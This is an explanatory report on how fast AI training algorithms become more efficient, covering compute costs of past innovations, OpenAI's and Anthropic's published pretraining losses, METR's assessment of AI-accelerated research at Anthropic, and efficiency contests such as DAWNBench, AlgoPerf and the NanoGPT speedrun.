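A method that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to invent. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments, including ablations, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is about 1/300 of the compute for the 2023 training run in the extrapolation above.

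A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so they can be checked without training a model. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used negligible FLOP but needed a cluster capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second, almost 600 times the capacity used for the Transformer paper.

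Among the other innovations, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year. The compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have fit under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, as would limiting it to eight H100 chips. The Transformer would have fit under both caps. Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

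The count leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the real totals are higher. But researchers under a cap would economize, and might look for different methods. The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues worry instead that a scale-dependent method can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers with little compute might invent it and then drop it. Forethought makes the reverse point that with 2026 budgets, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice.

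### Progress with compute held fixed

Forethought used figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency at the growing compute frontier improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, with almost all of the gain coming from the Transformer.

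This supports a narrower form of the compute-driven account. If the extrapolation is roughly right, growing compute budgets can account for about half of the measured growth rate, but only by increasing the value of a very small number of inventions. The account does best on its main prediction. If compute had stopped growing in 2018, most of the remaining gains would have come from better data and small improvements to other components.

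Davidson asks what this means for a future in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasts of that situation often depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling the total research effort to date doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, efficiency quadruples. More efficient algorithms let the same chips do more AI research. When r is above 1, that extra research more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating. Scale dependence inflates the estimate of r because researchers estimated its numerator while compute was growing, and compute would hardly grow in this scenario.

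Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure progress often, and he illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the apparent gain is 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the model this produces, the true gain is 2.5×.

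On a log scale, that correction lowers r by about a quarter. Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025 imply a cut of about half. Frequent measurement helps because the reference algorithm keeps changing. A company in 2026 compares its methods with last year's Transformer, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM isn't counted.

The argument rests on Davidson's guess about how companies measure their progress, which they don't publish. A cut of a quarter could also be decisive, because existing estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. If research inputs had tripled in Davidson's example, r would fall from 1.10 to 0.83. A self-sustaining acceleration happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, so modest corrections could change which outcome looks more likely. Measuring more often corrects the estimate of past gains, but it doesn't help researchers who need larger training runs to discover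 which methods work. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their newest methods perform at the previous year's budget.

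## Training records published by frontier developers

Outsiders have made most estimates of algorithmic efficiency so far, using what companies chose to disclose. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, responded with his company's losses. Each set of losses tracks one company's pretraining separately from the later stages of training, which also raise benchmark scores. But neither company disclosed the compute used to reach each loss, so the records don't measure algorithmic efficiency directly.

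### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He conceded that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, gives more figures, including scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

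| OpenAI model | Date | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%. At 0.761, that probability is about 47%.

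Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Even the slow rate of 0.022 a year overstates progress in most of the early years. At that rate, loss would fall by roughly 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was that large. From GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by only about 0.01 in two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was still close to GPT-4.

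Pretraining at OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded AI companies, barely improved on this measure for almost three years. It may be a stalled research direction, although OpenAI's models kept getting better throughout.

### Why the losses stopped falling

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort to reinforcement learning and reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. The move seems to have made sense, because GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, scored below o1, which had come out a few months earlier.

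Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability scores rose almost twice as fast from 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, recalls that pretraining had become boring and that most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. The LessWrong essay *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* had guessed that GPT-5 wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning. The published losses are consistent with that guess, but they don't show OpenAI's reasons or how it divided its staff and chips.

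Open models give a rough idea of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used pretraining loss and release date to predict the capability scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) wasn't reflected in pretraining loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

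Slow growth in training compute could also have kept OpenAI's loss flat, and it might have hidden efficiency gains. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, and the company uses half the compute to train a smaller model instead of a better one, efficiency doubles but the loss stays the same. A company with many users has good reason to do this, because smaller models also cost less to run. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether this happened.

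Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of testing on code. Recent models focus more on code in training, so they could get better at predicting it without improving as much on other text. Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of text hardly changed the results. That weakens Ord's objection, but the sample included none of the closed OpenAI models, and OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more abruptly than other developers did.

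OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would hide progress. Suppose, with invented token counts, that the old tokenizer split a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token would add up to 910 for the whole file, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would add up to 859. The total loss would fall by almost 6%, though the published per-token losses differ by less than 1%. The switch can't explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3, because it would affect only comparisons between models from before and after the change.

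OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. Random error from a small sample would tend to scatter the points and is less likely to produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall.

Help from AI systems could explain some of the fall in loss since February 2026, but not the flat stretch before it. More compute or researchers returning to pretraining could explain the fall equally well, and more than one of these probably contributed. The fall is strong evidence that pretraining hadn't reached a technical limit, since loss fell more in about nine months than in the previous three years. GPT-4.5 had already shown in early 2025 that a lower loss was possible, but OpenAI apparently didn't want to keep paying what it cost.

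### Anthropic's losses and its training compute

Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic. Its levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the test text and the tokenizer affect the score, but the changes over time are informative.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
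| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.04 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. Anthropic's pretraining progress therefore also sped up in 2026, but by a factor of about two, compared with seven at OpenAI. Acceleration at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's is purely an artifact.

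Anthropic's loss also stayed flat between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the models' capability scores differ by 10.5 points. Epoch AI estimated a tenfold gain from reasoning by assuming that the later model was basically the earlier one with reasoning training. The equal losses make that assumption more plausible.

Kaplan's comments on compute matter more for the compute-driven account. According to 机器之心, he said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, so training compute had become a much worse guide to capability than loss. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far less and that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute was used. Kaplan thought a developer might be able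 to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

If Anthropic's runs hardly grew while its loss fell faster, the growing value of old inventions can't explain much of its progress in 2026. This case fits the by-product account well, because under that account progress continues on a fixed budget.

But an upper limit doesn't show how much training compute grew. Anthropic's training runs could have grown from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still fit Kaplan's description. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that this ninefold growth would widen the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of only about 2.3, so growth below the limit probably wouldn't explain much. The word "most" also allows for larger runs, perhaps including the unreleased models. And a figure for one training run excludes the compute used for failed experiments and for any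 larger model whose output went into the training data.

Kaplan also said that compute was perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is compatible with his claim about algorithms, because researchers may need a huge number of chips to find a method that lets each training run use little compute. Compute would still drive progress, but by increasing how much research a company can do rather than the size of its largest run. Whitfill and colleagues modeled this as their second channel.

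### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. The team reviewed employee surveys and internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

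METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast in the year from October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025.

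The 1.9 estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it was about 1.7 before recent internal models were added, and that the public models alone could also be read as showing a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change in pace. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz also notes that the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that wishful thinking influenced their reading of the data.

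The 80% is harder to evaluate because the reasons for it are secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

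Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to have this effect. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If algorithms normally contribute 60% of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
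2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires a four- to ninefold increase in effective labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the new pace therefore takes more and more labor, and Cotra's guess for the current increase is about tenfold.

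Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold. The agreement is encouraging, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### How much credit belongs to compute

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind deserves much of the credit. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

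rate of software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor includes work done by AI. Researchers think of new methods and program the experiments, which need R&D compute to run. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, each additional chip becomes more valuable because there are more ideas to test. Tadepalli therefore expects Anthropic to have increased its R&D compute in proportion to the help it was getting from AI.

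METR's figures can serve as an example. On a log scale, 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67. Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.67 times as productive, and the company increased its R&D compute by the same factor:

| Source | Calculation | Contribution | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | 1.67^0.55 | 1.33× | 44% |
| More R&D compute | 1.67^0.45 | 1.26× | 36% |
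| Everything else | 1.9^0.2 | 1.14× | 20% |
| Total | 1.33 × 1.26 × 1.14 | 1.9× | 100% |

AI's share falls from 80% to 44%. (The example treats the whole acceleration as faster software progress. Cotra's first step would raise the multipliers but leave the shares alone.)

The result depends heavily on an increase in compute that Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives. If R&D compute had grown only half as much as productivity on a log scale, AI's share would be 57%. AI's share falls below half only if compute grew at least 73% as much as productivity on that scale. That may be realistic for a company that can easily buy or reassign chips, but chips are scarce, and Anthropic also needs them to train models and serve customers.

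Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation. But the equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which lies between the two opposite answers Whitfill and Wu got when they tried to estimate it.

The attribution also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI was the original cause of both contributions, and METR's 80% can still be right. Tadepalli's split is more practical because it shows what would happen without one of the inputs. In the example, without the extra compute, progress would have been about 1.5 times as fast as before instead of 1.9. He concludes that the result favors regulations that restrict R&D compute. It also matters for estimates of r, because AI systems working on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't have extra compute.

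Under Tadepalli's interpretation, the compute-driven account fits what happened at Anthropic quite well, provided "compute" means research compute. METR attributes most of the acceleration to additional research labor, which none of the three accounts directly predicts. More research effort should produce more efficiency whether researchers are seeking better scores or lower costs.

### The limits of disclosure

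A developer has reasons to care how fast its research appears to be speeding up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

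A small difference in an estimate can have large consequences. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A high figure can bring new obligations and calls for regulation, but it can also impress investors, so it isn't obvious whether a company would prefer to overestimate or underestimate it.

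Loss figures raise a similar problem. OpenAI published its losses while proposing that developers set limits based on them, and Kaplan published Anthropic's while arguing that such limits have serious drawbacks. One of his objections is that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so nobody would notice. Developers have little reason to do this without a binding limit, so the 2026 curves are more trustworthy than later ones might be if developers adopt such a limit.

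Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require a series of such snapshots, starting before the acceleration began, to show whether R&D compute grew along with the help from AI.

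## Contests that reward lower cost

Contests for low cost are the closest thing machine learning has to an experiment on the goal-directed account. The organizers set a performance level, entrants compete to reach it at the lowest cost, and a public list records each improvement and its date. If people find savings much faster once cost is the goal, the list should show it.

### DAWNBench

Researchers at Stanford launched DAWNBench in November 2017. Its main task was to train an image classifier until its five best guesses included the right category for 93% of ImageNet's held-out images. Entrants could choose any model, software and hardware, and they competed separately on training time and on the cost of renting the machines from a public cloud. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first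 contest with multiple entrants to score entries this way.

The organizers supplied the first entries themselves, using standard open-source code. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, gives their time and cost. The April 2018 records come from the leaderboard at the end of the first round, Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, and the later ones from its final version:

| Date | Fastest training | Cheapest training |
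|---|---|---|
| First entries | 10 days 10 hours | $1,112.64 |
| April 2018 | 30 min 43 s | $49.30 |
| September 2018 | 18 min 6 s | $12.60 |
| March 2020 | 2 min 38 s | $7.43 |

Training time fell about 5,700-fold and training cost about 150-fold. Much of the difference is due to parallelism, which makes training faster but not cheaper. A team at Alibaba Cloud held both final records. It paid $7.43 to train on one machine and $14.42 to train on 16 machines of the same type. If each machine cost the same per hour, the single machine took about 22 minutes, so using 16 made training about eight times faster and nearly doubled the cost. Chips working together have to keep exchanging results, and Coleman and colleagues found that some entries spent more than half their time on this.

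The 150-fold saving still combines better chips with better methods, but the April 2018 leaderboard makes it possible to separate the two roughly. The organizers' first entry used eight K80 chips, an old model. In January 2018 somebody trained ResNet-50 on a machine with eight newer V100 chips for $358, about a third of the original cost. In April fast.ai, a small group that teaches deep learning, did it on the same type of machine for $72. Newer chips therefore cut the cost by up to a factor of three, and better software and training methods cut it by another factor of five in three months. At the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured, better methods would have saved only about 12% in three months.

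One of fast.ai's methods was progressive resizing, which starts training on small images and enlarges them later. Halving an image's width and height cuts the arithmetic to roughly a quarter, so the method saves FLOP as well as time. The idea came from research on generating and sharpening images. Google's savings took less thought. It made its training 1.4 times faster by moving to a slightly newer version of its own software, and saved another 16% by replacing ResNet-50 with AmoebaNet, a design from an automated search.

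Times kept falling after the first round. In September 2018, fast.ai and its partners took 18 minutes with 128 V100s. By May 2019, Huawei took under three minutes, also with 128 V100s, though its machines may have had faster connections.

These rates favor the goal-directed account, but the contest scored time and money, so entrants worked mostly on using chips better rather than on reducing FLOP. Even the best entries underused their chips, some by as much as a factor of ten. The record holders of March 2020 still used ResNet-50, a design from 2015. By OpenAI's count, EfficientNet, public since May 2019, could reach almost the same accuracy with at most a tenth of the arithmetic. It ran poorly on the available chips, which probably explains why nobody won with it.

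A contest can also reward tricks. Coleman and colleagues reran the leading entries and found that training times varied by about 12% at most, too little to explain the large improvements, though one of fast.ai's entries reached the target accuracy in only three of five runs. The models also did about as well as a standard ResNet-50 on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr, so entrants hadn't simply fitted their methods to the test images. But Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) warns that a lower target accuracy would have rewarded shortcuts that prevent a model from ever becoming very accurate.

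### MLPerf and AlgoPerf

DAWNBench stopped taking entries in March 2020 because its organizers had helped found a larger contest, MLPerf. In MLPerf's closed division, entrants must use a prescribed model and optimizer and can change only a few settings. These rules make machines easier to compare but exclude most algorithmic progress. An open division allows other models and optimizers.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) compares the benchmark's first two rounds, held six months apart on the same hardware. The best 16-chip results were 1.3 times faster on average in the second round, even though the organizers had raised some accuracy targets. The number of chips used for the fastest results overall grew 5.5-fold. Some of the improvement came from a rule change that allowed an optimizer suited to training on many chips.

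The latest round, in November 2026, mostly shows the effect of new chips. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin chips completed the task based on DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, while 1,024 of its older GB300s took 8.03 minutes. The task is only a tiny part of training the full model. In the June round, NVIDIA finished it in 2.02 minutes with 8,192 GB300s. That run was four times as fast as the one with 1,024 GB300s but used eight times as many chips, so it took about twice as much chip time.

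MLPerf easily attracts entrants. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists 20 organizations, mostly companies that sell or rent hardware, such as AMD, Dell and Oracle. One of the organizers says in the article that hardware providers use the contest to showcase their products.

AlgoPerf, run by the same industry group, MLCommons, instead fixes the hardware, models and data, and lets entrants change only the training algorithm. It also controls for tuning effort, since a new optimizer can look better than an old one just because its inventors spent longer choosing its settings. In one track, every entrant gets the same small number of tuning attempts. In the other, the algorithm must choose its own settings, and the time this takes counts toward its training time.

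MLCommons announced the first AlgoPerf results in August 2024. Distributed Shampoo won the first track, training models about 28% faster than a carefully tuned variant of Adam, the standard optimizer. Shampoo accounts for how the parameters in a matrix interact, while Adam scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track, training about 8% faster than the baseline. AlgoPerf has since become a rolling leaderboard.

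These margins are much smaller than DAWNBench's. AlgoPerf's baseline was already well tuned, an entry had to work on several quite different tasks, and nobody could gain from newer chips. The contest gave engineers a reason to make Shampoo fast and gave everyone else better evidence that it was worth using, but it didn't prompt Shampoo's invention, which dates from 2018.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

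One productive contest for language models started without a sponsor or a prize. In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy published code that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on text from the web. On eight H100 chips it took 45 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28, which is equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 4%. Keller Jordan turned this into a race to reach the same loss in less time, with the rules and records in his code repository, *modded-nanogpt*. Entrants use the same eight chips and text, but can change the architecture, the optimizer and the code.

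The record fell to about three minutes by January 2025. Five entries gave the largest savings:

| Date | Main changes | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× |
| October 2024 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× |
| October 2024 | Several small design changes, including a different function for each unit (ReLU²) and normalization inside attention (QK-norm) | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× |
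| November 2024 | Shortcuts that carry the input directly to later layers, a limit on extreme outputs | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32× |
| November 2024 | Longer passages, with attention restricted to nearby tokens | 7.2 → 5.0 | 1.43× |

Together these entries made training five times faster. The rest of the 15-fold improvement came from more than a dozen entries with smaller gains. Several of the big savings used ideas that had already been published, including rotary encoding, ReLU² and QK-norm. Entrants found out which of these ideas worked together and which weren't worth the time they took.

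The record then stayed near three minutes for about six months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that entrants, starting in July 2025, cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and that many of their improvements had never appeared outside the repository. By April 2026 the record was under 90 seconds, according to lzwjava's *NanoGPT Speedrun*, though this is an AI-written summary of the project and so a weaker source than the repository.

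Low costs helped entrants make progress. Renting eight H100s for three minutes costs about $1.20 at $3 per chip-hour, so an entrant can try many ideas for little money. New entrants also start from the current record holder's code, so they don't have to repeat the earlier work.

### Muon

Muon, the contest's best-known invention, reduced training time by 21% when Jordan introduced it in October 2024. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* traces Muon to original research in the speedrun's code and counts it among the deeper contributions.

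Most of the parameters in a Transformer belong to matrices, and Muon treats each matrix as a unit when it adjusts them after a batch of text. Leaving out a refinement to the momentum, it has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient G, a matrix that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Add it to a decaying total of earlier gradients: M ← 0.95M + G. This total is the momentum, and it smooths out differences between batches.
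2. Divide M by its overall size to get X, so that the next step stays stable.
3. Replace X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Do this five times.
4. Multiply X by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameter matrix.

The third step evens out the adjustment. Any matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In a language model, a few strong directions usually dominate M, and the weak ones hardly affect the parameters even though they may contain useful information. Suppose M has three directions with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1. Step 2 scales them to about 0.995, 0.0995 and 0.00995. After five rounds of step 3, they are 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70, so the weakest direction now affects the parameters about as much as the strongest.

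A singular value decomposition can equalize the strengths exactly, but it is slow on AI chips. Muon's approximation uses only matrix multiplication, which these chips do very quickly, and usually adds less than 1% to the arithmetic. The speedrun uses Adam for the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, including those that represent individual tokens.

Large developers soon adopted Muon. The Chinese company Moonshot used a variant called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, and Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5. Independent tests at larger scale find smaller gains than Muon's early reputation suggested, and adoption alone doesn't show how much compute it saves in a large model. But companies risked expensive training runs on a method from an amateur race, so the contest evidently produced something useful beyond its own leaderboard.

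Muon also supports the goal-directed account, because its developers were explicitly trying to reduce training time. It fits the strongest form of the compute-driven account poorly, since the experiments needed only eight chips, although deciding to trust it in a large model did require larger experiments.

### Comparing the speedrun with ordinary progress

From 45 minutes in May 2024 to 90 seconds in April 2026 is a 30-fold improvement, or about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated about threefold a year for language models in general. The contest therefore looks about 1.6 times as fast on a log scale, but its rate has varied enormously:

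| Period | Record | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min → 3 min | Over 50× |
| January to October 2025 | 3 min → 2 min 20 s | About 1.4× |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 2 min 20 s → under 90 s | At least 2.4× |

The first period is a bad guide to what a contest can achieve, because Karpathy's code was a clear, simple reproduction of an old model, and nobody had tried to make it as fast as possible. Entrants could add years of published improvements in a few months. A commercial lab had presumably adopted many of these already, so it couldn't have made the same gains. After January 2025 the record time halved in about 15 months. That is a speedup of about 1.7 times per year, which is slower than the general trend.

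That comparison may be unfair to the contest, though, because entrants can't change the training text, and better text has been a major source of progress elsewhere. Patel and Han found that newer training recipes, tested on fixed data, improved compute efficiency only 3.7-fold over six years, or about 1.24-fold a year. The speedrun has improved faster than that, even since its easy early savings ran out.

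The speedrun also uses a different unit, time on one type of machine, so it rewards lower-precision arithmetic and faster code even if the number of operations stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that training time is close to what people pay for, but that comparisons are dubious unless the hardware and software stay the same. The speedrun fixes the hardware but lets entrants rewrite the software, so an unknown part of its 30-fold gain would disappear if entries were scored in FLOP.

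No one knows how fast the record would have fallen without a contest. Many people work on small language models anyway, and some of the winning ideas would have appeared in ordinary papers. The contest probably did more to speed up combining these ideas than inventing them.

### AI agents as entrants

Efficiency contests suit AI agents because scoring is automatic and each attempt is short. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent gets the code of one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some versions also include a hint, which can be as detailed as a research-paper-style description of the improvement. The reasoning models of the time struggled even with hints.

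A year later, agents were setting records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) ran two of them, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, for about two weeks. They competed on a newer track of the speedrun that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

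Finding the 2% saving took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At an average of 1.4 chip-hours per run, it would take about half a million more runs to recover that compute. This is a harsh test, since a good method can also be used in much larger models. But the track sets no time limit, so an optimizer can win by taking fewer steps that each require more work, without necessarily reducing total compute.

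The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods people had already published, but much worse at inventing new ones. In one stage, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of the agents' ideas beat the baseline. The winning entry relied heavily on Contra-Muon, a human contribution that Claude Code found only because a restart made it look at the latest public entries.

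They also rejected some methods too quickly. When they tried a new optimizer, they didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate, and Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Prime Intellect suspects that they abandoned some promising directions as a result. Human researchers can make the same mistake, and a useful method can stall because its early tests were unfair.

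In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder problem, asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. This fits the pattern in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which notes that agents make progress when success is easy to check, but that in much of AI research it isn't.

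If these results hold up, agents will make cost targets more effective. A company that can state a target precisely could have agents search for savings continuously. The agents would probably exhaust the easy combinations sooner, and then need new ideas to combine from people or better agents.

### Cost targets that attract few entrants

OpenAI opened a leaderboard for algorithmic efficiency in April 2020, about two weeks after DAWNBench closed, but abandoned it after a final update that June. OpenAI reused the image and translation targets from Hernandez and Brown's study and scored entries by the total compute used in training. Anyone could enter by editing the tables and submitting the supporting calculations.

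The newest result in those tables is EfficientNet, from May 2019, so the leaderboard never recorded an advance made after it opened. One table also contains an apparent arithmetic error, which somebody would probably have noticed if the contest had been active. It lists a tenfold saving for EfficientNet over ResNet-50, but the compute figures beside it differ by a factor of 23.

Matching AlexNet was probably a less appealing target than the speedrun's. Hardly anyone in 2020 needed a classifier only as good as AlexNet, whereas a fast way to train a small language model is useful to anyone who wants to test ideas for a larger one. The compute needed to enter wasn't the problem, since matching AlexNet with EfficientNet takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the speedrun's first entry used.

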